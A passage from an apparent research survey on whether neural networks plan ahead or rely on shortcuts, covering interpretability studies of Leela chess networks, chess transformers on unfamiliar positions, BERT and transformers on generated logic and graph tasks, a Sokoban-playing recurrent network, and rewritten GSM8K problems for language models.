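Signs of look-ahead also appeared on these puzzles, which makes a failure of look-ahead a less likely explanation for the wrong answers. Patching the third move's square had the same pattern of effects as on solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller. A probe found the third move's square up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching this square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By that standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test this way.

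They also measured how often look-ahead changes the choice of move, which the original study had not done. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still led just before the last layer, they cut the connection in head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles. It lost its lead in 9.8% when they instead cut all 4,095 other connections in the head, and in 5.8% when they cut only the strongest of those. When they cut both the original connection and the matching one in a second head, the share rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control.

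These results are stronger evidence than a drop in log odds because they show that the network would have ranked a different move first. The true share could be higher, since the information can travel by other routes. But the right move was often only narrowly ahead at this stage, with a median probability of 39%, so a small change could displace it. The 2,068 puzzles are also only about a quarter of the forgotten set.

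#### The filters behind the forgotten puzzles

Failures selected in this way are not a representative sample of Leela's failures. To count as forgotten, a puzzle had to be hard for the small network, have a fairly forced reply, and have the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer. Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. The last two conditions exclude many cases where Leela gets the winning line wrong. The set can therefore show that Leela sometimes fails even when look-ahead works, but not how often look-ahead goes wrong.

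The condition about intermediate layers also lets in some lucky guesses, because any of the 15 readings before the final output can qualify a puzzle. If each had an independent 5% chance of putting the right move first by accident, 54% of all puzzles would qualify. The real readings are far from independent, so the share would be much lower. Lucky guesses are still a risk because early layers favor captures, and 77.9% of the right moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures. In one of the published examples, a queen sacrifice that captures on b1 already has a probability of 63% after the first layer.

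Sandmann and colleagues consider this possibility and point out that 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved after the last attention step, so in most cases the change comes at the end of the network, long after the early preference for captures. The ablation results also make it unlikely that guesses account for most of the set, though they do not rule out that guesses account for a sizeable minority.

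The filters also affect the description of the puzzles. The 87.3% share with sacrifices is partly a result of choosing puzzles that the small network fails, which favours sacrifices in any case. In a general collection of 10,000 Lichess puzzles without that filter, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. So forgotten puzzles do involve sacrifices more often, but the general collection gives a better idea of how much more often.

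#### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela's later layers favour safe moves, which usually work in ordinary games but not in these puzzles. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. The researchers used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to score features of a position, such as king safety and threats against a player, and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change these scores. Early and middle layers gave more weight to attack, and later layers to safety.

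They then tested whether this preference causes the failures. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in Leela's activations that makes it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. The adjusted network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on the general collection rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions had much less effect, so the improvement depends on the concept.

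In the general collection, the adjustment fixed 519 puzzles and spoiled 129. It fixed 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. For these shares to add up to 519, the collection must contain roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer solved. So about 240 of the 519 fixed puzzles had no earlier solution to restore.

This makes the 71.7% harder to interpret. When most of the right moves in a set are sacrifices, a network that becomes more likely to attack will find more of them, whether or not it had already worked out the line. The adjustment was considerably more successful on forgotten puzzles than on the others, which supports the idea that it often uncovers an existing solution. But these puzzles may also be easier to fix because the right move is already close to first place.

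Leela's policy output learns to imitate the results of a search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on each forgotten puzzle, and the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The failures therefore don't seem to come from a search that favors the safe move, since training on these positions would have rewarded the right one. The positions probably never came up in training, and Leela appears to apply a preference that suits the positions that did.

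The forgotten puzzles show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that Leela didn't look ahead. Solved puzzles alone could suggest that it plays the right move because it looks ahead and fails when it doesn't. The forgotten puzzles also make estimates of how much look-ahead contributes to playing strength less reliable if they rely only on finding signs of it, since the final layer can discard the result. In the general collection, however, failures in which no layer finds the solution are more common, and look-ahead may behave quite differently there.

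### Boards unlike those in training

Composed problems are somewhat unusual, but nobody knows exactly which positions Leela was trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, avoided this difficulty by training their own network, which is not a version of Leela. It has 270 million parameters, takes a position as a line of text, and was trained on about 528 million positions to imitate the move that Stockfish chooses. Before training, the team removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece, such as positions with three white queens. They could then test the network on positions they knew were not in its training data.

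They checked whether its moves were legal, which nothing in the program enforced, and whether they were among Stockfish's top choices.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
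| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network clearly learned more than a list of positions, since it almost always makes legal moves on boards it could not have memorised. Its few illegal moves on unfamiliar puzzles all involved pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose the king. Even with pinned pieces, it failed in only 4 of 342 cases.

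How good the network's moves look depends heavily on which positions are tested. On puzzles, unfamiliar pieces lower its agreement with Stockfish's first choice by about 3 percentage points. On positions from games, extra pieces lower it by about 26. A researcher who tested only one kind of position would conclude either that the network adapts almost perfectly (puzzles) or that it adapts badly (game positions).

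Mészáros and colleagues explain that a puzzle has only one good move, which makes it easier for the network to match Stockfish. In the game positions, the network's moves may be better than the comparison with Stockfish suggests. A player with three queens can usually win in many ways, so a move outside Stockfish's top ten may still win easily. It would be fairer to measure how much each move reduces the player's chances of winning.

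The high figure for shuffled starting positions, 88.8%, is misleading in the other direction. Only pawns and knights can move at the start, and neither Stockfish nor the network ever moves a pawn one square, which leaves 12 moves. A random choice among them would be in Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time, so the network does only slightly better than chance. Its 22.7% agreement with Stockfish's first choice is more meaningful, since a random choice would agree about 8% of the time.

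Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, so players can't rely on memorised openings. The rules and tactics are otherwise almost the same, so a network that works out its moves should lose little when it switches. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, ahead of only the weakest version. On Lichess, however, its rating was about the same, 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches equally well in either game, while human players also lose their memorised openings. If so, the network's Lichess rating didn't fall because its opponents also played worse in Chess960.

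The network came last in a third game, Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black has to capture every pawn instead of giving checkmate. Yet it won 76 of its 250 games as Black against versions of Stockfish adapted to Horde. Knowing that captures are usually good would help here, even without any calculation.

These tests suggest that the network has learned general rules of movement, but that its judgement of moves depends more on familiar positions. Learned patterns explain this better than a general search procedure does. The tests are weaker evidence on whether the network looks a few moves ahead in familiar positions, because Mészáros and colleagues measured only its moves, not its internal activity.

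In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) did examine internal activity. They used a third network, which also has 270 million parameters but which an earlier team had trained without removing any unusual positions. They trained probes to recognise six strategic concepts in its activations, such as control of the centre or a knight on a secure advanced square. The standard positions came from a collection of 1,500 that experts had already sorted by concept. For Chess960, experts chose and labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept.

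When the team trained the probes on standard chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell. The most successful kind of probe detected the advanced knight in 83.6% of standard cases and 72.4% of Chess960 cases. The paper's abstract reports a general drop of 10–20%, but the drops in its detailed results range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding.

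The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. A probe trained on one collection of positions may pick up features peculiar to that collection and so do worse on another, even if the network represents the concept equally well in both. Training the probes on Chess960 positions might have ruled this out, but accuracy was even lower for several concepts. The authors suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. The 240 positions may also have been too few to train the probes. Recognising a well-placed knight requires judging only the present position, so the study doesn't test look-ahead.

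### Tools trained on ordinary games

Lin and colleagues also studied Leela, but they used a newer network called BT4, so their results don't directly confirm or contradict those on the older one. They trained simplified replacements for the network's layers on about 12.5 million positions from ordinary rated Lichess games rather than on puzzles. Each replacement breaks a layer's work into many small features, only a few of which are active at once. Some have a clear meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". The team can trace a pathway from the board to a particular move by switching features off and observing the effects.

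Unlike Jenner's, this approach doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which squares matter. But most of the detailed evidence comes from one position. In that position, White can give checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture.

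Lin and colleagues found three features that carry information from the bishop's square to h7. Blocking this information reduced the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice as much of each feature as was present reduced it to 0.7%, but this goes beyond removing information and may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. In another test, they copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, as if Black's rook protected the pawn, and the probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%.

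The most surprising result is that removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The researchers argue that BT4 gives too much weight to defense in this position. This resembles the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in the older network, and it may be a common weakness of networks trained this way.

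One position is enough to establish that such a failure occurs, but not how often defensive features hide a winning move in other positions. The explanation is credible because removing the pawn and switching off its feature have closely matching effects. A checkmate in one move is also an odd choice for studying how a network plans, because the network has to recognise which squares each piece controls but has no later moves to work out. Lin and colleagues do include an additional example in which they recover the kind of look-ahead that Jenner's team reported.

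Their broader measurements use many more positions, sampled from real games and also grouped by BT4's confidence. For each position, they compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared 7.05% of their combined features, compared with 0.17% for features chosen at random. The overlap was 1.63% when BT4 clearly preferred one move and 8.39% when it had no clear preference. It was highest, at 13.7%, when both moves began from the same square, as one would expect if the two pathways share information about the piece that moves.

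This small overlap is the basis for their claim that BT4 processes rival moves largely in parallel. Because the sample comes from real games, the claim is more likely to hold for ordinary play than one based only on filtered puzzles. But the overlap doesn't show whether BT4 searches, because a separate learned pattern for each move would also produce mostly separate pathways.

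## Tasks whose examples the experimenter generates

No one can list all the regularities in millions of chess positions, so it is hard to be sure which ones a chess network relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a program that generates every example. They then know how common each kind of item is, can compute the right answers, and can train a network from scratch only on these examples. They can also measure how well a suspected shortcut predicts the answers, and remove it or add one to see how the network's accuracy changes. But the generating program, like a filter, determines which items are common and which are rare.

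### Logic problems sampled in two ways

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022) tested whether BERT, an early language model, could learn deduction from a generated task called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is shy"), some rules ("If shy and calm, then kind") and a question ("Is Alice kind?"). The answer is true if the facts and rules prove that Alice is kind, and false otherwise. With only the fact and rule above, the answer is false because nothing proves that Alice is calm. The meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and takes up to six steps of deduction.

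BERT is large enough to solve these problems. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer does one round of deduction, and this version got every answer right. If a trained BERT fails, the cause must be what it learned rather than a limit on what it can compute.

The team generated problems in two ways. In the rule-first method, they picked the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, filled in the rules, then worked out the answer. In the label-first method, they decided which adjectives would be true, then picked facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but in different proportions. The team generated 560,000 problems with each method and trained a separate BERT on each set. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of deduction steps.

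| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

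The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a network that had learned deduction should do well on both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. Their conclusion is most convincing for the label-first network, which did better than the rule-first network on its own kind of problem but got only two thirds of the one-step rule-first problems right. The rule-first network, however, got 96% of the three-step label-first problems right, so it may have learned something close to deduction for short chains.

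Training on both kinds of problem did not fix this. The resulting BERT got at least 95.6% right at every depth on new problems from the same mixture. But when the team changed the label-first method slightly, so that problems tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%, barely better than chance.

#### Counting rules instead of applying them

BERT could do well within one set because some simple features of a problem, such as the number of rules, predict its answer. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but can never make a provable one unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true".

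The number of rules in a problem can help predict the answer, as a small invented example shows. Suppose there are three adjectives, A, B and C. The only fact is A, and the question is whether C is true. There are six possible rules with a single condition, such as "if A, then B". C is provable if the problem includes "if A, then C", or both "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". With one rule chosen at random, C is provable 17% of the time. With two, three, four and five rules, the figures are 40%, 65%, 87% and 100%. Someone who answers "true" whenever there are at least three rules and "false" otherwise, without reading the rules, will get 79% right on a test with equal numbers of problems of each size. If a second program generates only two-rule problems, and C is true in half of them, the same person will always answer "false" and get 50% right.

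The effect is also strong in the real rule-first data, where 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules are true, compared with 49.9% of those with 38. To test whether BERT used this, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems and discarded most of them, so that true and false were about equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The original rule-first BERT scored 88.3% on the six-step problems in this balanced set, down from 95.5%, so it had been relying partly on the number of rules. A BERT trained on the balanced set did better on the six-step label-first problems (68.1% compared with 57.3%) but was still far from solving them.

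Many other features also predict the answer, including the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and removing several at once soon requires generating many more problems. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts and an average rule length in one narrow range, 97.5% are true. Only 25 of every 1,000 such problems are false, so a balanced set can keep just 50, and the program has to generate 20 times as many problems to compensate. If the problems must also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are true and the factor is about 56. Zhang and colleagues argue that removing every such feature from the training data is infeasible.

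### Graphs designed to make heuristics useless

A later study, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024), had more success with a similar task. It gave small transformers a list of one-way links between numbered points, with a start and a goal. The links never formed a loop. The transformer had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal, which is equivalent to choosing the next step of a proof when every rule has one condition.

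The team measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps one has to search from the start to identify the right branch. The lookahead can be much smaller than the distance to the goal. If one branch reaches the goal after ten steps and the only other branch is a dead end after one, finding the dead end is enough to identify the right branch, so the lookahead is 1.

The obvious way to generate graphs is to put the points in order, link each one to between one and four earlier points, and choose the start and goal at random. The lookahead in these graphs is typically 1 or 2 and almost never above 6, so a heuristic that checks only the next step or two usually works. A network trained on these graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some graphs with that lookahead.

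The team's balanced method starts by choosing the lookahead. For a lookahead of 8, the program builds a chain of eight links from the start to the goal, then adds other branches from the start that are at least as long, so a network can't rule out a branch because it ends early. With only these branches, the start would be the only point with no incoming links and every other point would have exactly one, which might allow another heuristic. The program therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, adds extra points with random links, and then shuffles the points' numbers. It also makes every lookahead equally common in training, up to the largest that fits.

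A six-layer network trained on 883 million balanced graphs was almost perfect on new balanced graphs and on graphs generated in the obvious way. Another network, trained only on lookaheads of up to 12, could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger, so it had not learned a procedure that works at any distance.

#### The algorithm inside the network

Saparov and colleagues then looked for the algorithm behind these answers. For each input, they changed individual attention weights to see which ones mattered, and altered parts of the input to see what information each of those weights depended on. From this they reconstructed how information moved from layer to layer.

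They found that the network keeps a set of reachable points for each point and merges these sets from layer to layer. If the set for point 1 includes 3, and the set for point 3 includes 5, the next layer can add 5 to the set for point 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, so a few layers can cover a long path. In practice, the network often merged smaller sets than it could have, which helps explain why training on lookaheads up to 12 did not generalize much beyond 12.

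The team tested 2,000 new graphs, 100 for each lookahead, and this algorithm accounted for almost all the examples in the trained networks. The same analysis did not find it in a network with random weights. This is good evidence of a general procedure, though the team notes that the network may also use heuristics on some examples. The procedure examines all the branches at once, so it goes beyond lookahead along a single line. It compares the branches only by whether they lead to the goal, which is all the task requires.

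Shortcuts are probably part of the reason that BERT failed on SimpleLogic and that these networks, whose examples had the shortcuts removed, succeeded. But the graph network was also trained on more than 1,500 times as many examples, and SimpleLogic is harder in one respect, since its rules can have several conditions.

#### Larger graphs

The team trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starts for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero for the largest. Making the networks bigger did not reliably help on graphs of up to 31 points. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier but did not solve the problem. When the team trained networks to predict each step of a systematic search, three layers were enough to learn it, but larger graphs remained difficult. Bigger networks learned from fewer examples, but the extra computation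 they needed cancelled out that benefit.

Saparov and colleagues suggest that future transformers will not learn to search robustly with standard training. That goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from small networks trained on a single task. They acknowledge that much larger networks, or a training schedule that starts with easier graphs, might do better.

### Paths in trees

In an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a related algorithm in a simpler setting. They used trees with 16 points, each with at most two branches below it. The goal is always an endpoint, and the network has to give the whole path from the top of the tree to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, a six-layer transformer gave the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

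The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer stores each link in one place, and each of the next five layers can climb one level of the tree. To test this explanation, the team swapped the output of a layer's attention head between two trees that have the same point at the relevant height above the goal. The swap should make no difference if the explanation is right, and the network kept almost all of its performance for paths of up to five links.

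Longer paths don't fit into five steps, so the network also works out other sections of the tree in parallel and joins them. The team replaced these stored sections with ones from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four links away and little effect at five, but did considerable damage at greater distances.

For long paths, the network also has a heuristic that raises the probability of points directly below the current one that are not endpoints. If the goal is several steps away, an endpoint directly below is always wrong, and in a small tree with a long path there are often few other choices. The balance between the algorithm and the heuristic depends on the length of the path, so researchers who tested the network only on short paths would see only the algorithm.

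Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on lists of links in random order, but analysed it only on lists that run from the bottom of the tree to the top. They say that other orders seem to involve similar mechanisms with minor variations, but this observation is preliminary.

Trees also make working backwards unusually easy, because each point has only one point directly above it. The network can climb from the goal without having to choose a branch, so it looks ahead but does not search. In Saparov's graphs, a point can have several incoming links, so working backwards can require a choice too. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses the tree task mathematically for a one-layer transformer that writes down its steps. The transformer first writes the path from the goal to the top and then reverses it. Writing the steps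 lets it do with one layer what Brinkmann's network needs several layers to do.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is closer to chess because a bad move can ruin the position many moves later. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so a box in the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC on this game through rewards alone, without a search program or a model of the rules. DRC keeps a memory for each square of the grid, and its main version updates three layers three times before each move.

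#### How trained agents defined the hard levels

In *boxoban levels*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released three sets of generated levels, two of which they had filtered adversarially. The 1,001,000 easy levels were left "unfiltered". For the 500,000 medium levels, the team trained a small version of DRC that solved about 95% of the easy levels, then kept new levels that it failed ten times in a row. For the 3,332 hard levels, they trained the main version on easy and medium levels and again kept levels that it failed ten times.

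Requiring ten failures removes most of the bad luck discussed earlier. Impossible levels would always meet this requirement, much as wrong labels pass other filters. But Guez and colleagues report that a search program guided by a small network solved 94% of the hard levels, so at most 6% are impossible.

The reference model for the hard set is a DRC network, the same design that other teams later studied. Judging from the filtered language tests, the levels are therefore probably harder for DRC networks than for other kinds.

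#### Extra thinking time

If a network plans, more time before its first move should help. Guez and colleagues made DRC wait for up to ten steps before moving, and its success rate on medium levels rose by about 5%. A simpler network did not benefit. Without the filter, there would have been almost no room for improvement, because DRC eventually solved 99% of the unfiltered levels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the choice of levels can change the direction of a trend. As they trained a DRC network, the benefit of thinking time grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. One likely reason is that the network learned to solve more of the medium levels without extra time. A researcher who tested only medium levels might have concluded that the network relied less on planning as training went on.

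DRC also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Its represented plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it seems to gain thinking time without being told to wait. Extra time also stopped it from pushing the first box onto a target too early in levels where this could block the other boxes.

#### Changing the represented plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself in DRC's activations. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. The probes did much better with the activations than with the board alone. They also improved when the network had extra time, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

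To test whether DRC uses this information, the team made levels with a short route and a longer one. They designed 25 levels for the player's route and 25 for a box's route, then rotated and reflected each to get 200 of each type. Normally the network takes the short route. They changed its activations to represent that it would never use the short route and would start along the long one. For the player's route, the network then solved 90% to 99% of levels by the long route, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. For the box's route, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

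In a 2025 revision of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues objected that most of these levels did not require long-term planning. They trained and tested their own probes on the hard set. Changing the represented direction of a box altered its movement as intended in 49% of cases, but changing the player's direction worked in only 7%. The network often did not push a box into an obvious dead end. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked, the figures rose to 83% and 21%, partly because each case had three chances.

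The player's represented route therefore seemed to control behaviour almost completely on the handmade levels and hardly at all on the hard ones. The levels are probably part of the reason, since a handmade level offers a second route that works and a random change to a hard level often doesn't. But the two teams also changed the activations in different ways and defined success differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the levels matter. The evidence is stronger for the represented box movements because they affect behaviour in both kinds of level.

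#### Whether DRC searches

Bush and colleagues think DRC uses something like search. In their examples, it extends plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. Taufeeque's team concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. They found no representation of the value of each plan, and extra thinking time did not help more on levels where a standard search program had to examine more positions. They accept that DRC might search with a different heuristic.

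A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains more of the mechanism. It reports that parts of a DRC-type network store the direction in which a box will leave each square. The connections between these parts extend the plan one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, and negative values mark obstacles. This evidence is much more specific than the evidence from chess, and it makes it very unlikely that the network relies on a simple list of memorised positions. It is good evidence of look-ahead, but a network can build and repair a single plan this way without comparing several complete plans.

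### Arithmetic in language models

Arithmetic problems are also easy to generate. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models solve them with a "bag of heuristics", so correct answers may not mean that a model has learned the method taught in school. One neuron in the study most strongly promotes the answers 5, 005 and 05. The researchers classified it under two heuristics, one for results that match the digits 005 and another for results between 4 and 6.

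Such heuristics can combine to produce an exact answer. In an invented example, 47 + 36, one neuron might respond to the rough size of the two numbers and promote answers in the 80s. Another might respond to the final digits, 7 and 6, and promote answers that end in 3. Neither neuron carries out the addition, but together they favour 83. In Brinkmann's tree network, by contrast, each layer continues from where the previous one stopped.

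The difference may come partly from the training data. Saparov's team designed millions of graphs to make heuristics fail, but ordinary text isn't designed to do that for arithmetic. Finding an algorithm in a small network trained on balanced data is therefore evidence that a transformer can learn it, but only weak evidence that a language model has learned it. Brinkmann and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. They also gave each node in a tree two tokens, one for when a link starts there and one for when a link ends there, which avoids a complication that language models face.

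Generated tasks also can't show how often a language model searches in ordinary use. Saparov's team made every lookahead equally common, but no one knows how many everyday prompts require five steps of search, or whether the model recognises them as the same kind of problem when the wording changes. When researchers give generated problems to an existing language model, they don't control its training, so it may have seen very similar problems before. Tests that use rewritten school mathematics problems have the same difficulty.

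## Rewritten and previously seen problems in tests of language models

To test whether a language model relies on questions it has already seen, researchers change details that should not affect the method of solution, such as names or numbers, and compare its scores on the two versions. They can also keep the method but make the setting unfamiliar. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 35 is 62, but in base nine it is 63, because 7 and 5 make one nine with three left over. A model that has learned how addition works should manage both, while one that mostly recalls sums should do much worse in base nine.

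If a model scores lower on the rewritten questions, its original score depended on something the rewriting changed. The model may have memorized the original questions, but the new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, a longer text gives more chances for error, and an added sentence can make the question ambiguous. Some changes, such as switching arithmetic to base nine, make questions harder for people too.

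A drop in score on rewritten problems may also be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then a rewritten version of each. It goes from right to wrong on 12 and from wrong to right on 5, so its score falls by 7 points. If rewriting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven.

### School problems with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GSM8K's school-level word problems. The Apple team picked 100 test questions at random and turned each into a template, replacing the names and numbers with placeholders and adding conditions to keep the answer sensible. They generated 50 versions from each template, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models.

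Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on average on the new versions than on the 100 original problems. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o's score barely changed (95% to 94.9%). Changing the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

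#### Chance and the 100 originals

The new score is precise because it uses fifty versions of each question, but the old score comes from only 100 answers. For a model that gets about 85% right, the margin of error on 100 questions is about 7 points either way. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better.

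Two of those four differences may come from a mistake in the published table. It lists the same score on the new versions, 74.6%, and the same standard deviation for Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned variant, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. It also lists 25.6% for both variants of Gemma 7B, which scored 50% and 33% on the originals. It looks as if someone copied one row into another.

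The analysis by ICLR Blogposts found some evidence of a general decline when it compared several models. This evidence is weaker than it appears from the count of 22 out of 25. Many of the models are closely related, and all of them answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions happened to have easy numbers, every model's score would tend to drop.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, so the variation is itself the problem. Gemma 2 9B failed some versions of questions it had answered correctly, although only the names had changed. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised the originals. A model that makes occasional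 mistakes would also fail some versions of a question it had once got right.

#### Larger numbers

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and compared each question with its own versions. Their statistical model is

log odds of a correct answer = b + v

where b is the baseline for the template and v applies only to the new versions. For eight of the 20 models, v was significantly different from zero. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests, so the change is probably real for most of the eight.

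But the new versions also contain larger numbers. Critics writing in ICLR Blogposts had noticed this in the original paper's example template. The original question is about 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce that question.

Długosz and colleagues measured the effect by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. For 62, 31, 8 and 9 the sum is 5.1, and for 300, 50, 40 and 60 it is 7.6. When they added this quantity to the statistical model, v was no longer significant for four of the eight language models. The new versions tend to have larger numbers, so the two effects are hard to separate and each estimate becomes less certain. The result therefore doesn't prove that v is zero for those four models.

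Arithmetic seems to explain part of the drop. In the original study, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a solution takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the model would get all four right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions. That difference would account for 2.3 points of the 7.9-point drop.

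Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the eight worked examples that begin each prompt. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant in any of the four new formats. The small model Phi-2 stopped showing a drop when it wrote a program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma 2B stopped showing one when the examples listed the quantities under a heading, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the researchers found no better explanation than learned patterns. They present these explanations as hypotheses, but the results make it unlikely that the drop has the same cause in every model. The models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

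#### Longer questions

In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems longer. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A longer version adds a third rate after 25 minutes, and the longest also adds a discount for large bills. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and to 41.8% with two. OpenAI's o1-preview stayed between 92% and 96% throughout.

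The researchers thought two results fitted their pattern-matching explanation. As clauses were added, accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, and scores varied more from one set of 100 questions to the next. But each new clause adds calculations, and each calculation lowers the chance of getting them all right. Lower accuracy would also be expected to make scores vary more. On 100 independent questions, the standard deviation is 3 points at 90% accuracy and 4.9 points at 60%.

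### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added a clause that sounds relevant but does not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

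When problems included such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. The drop was significant for every model, according to ICLR Blogposts. One extra number can hardly make the arithmetic hard enough to explain drops this large.

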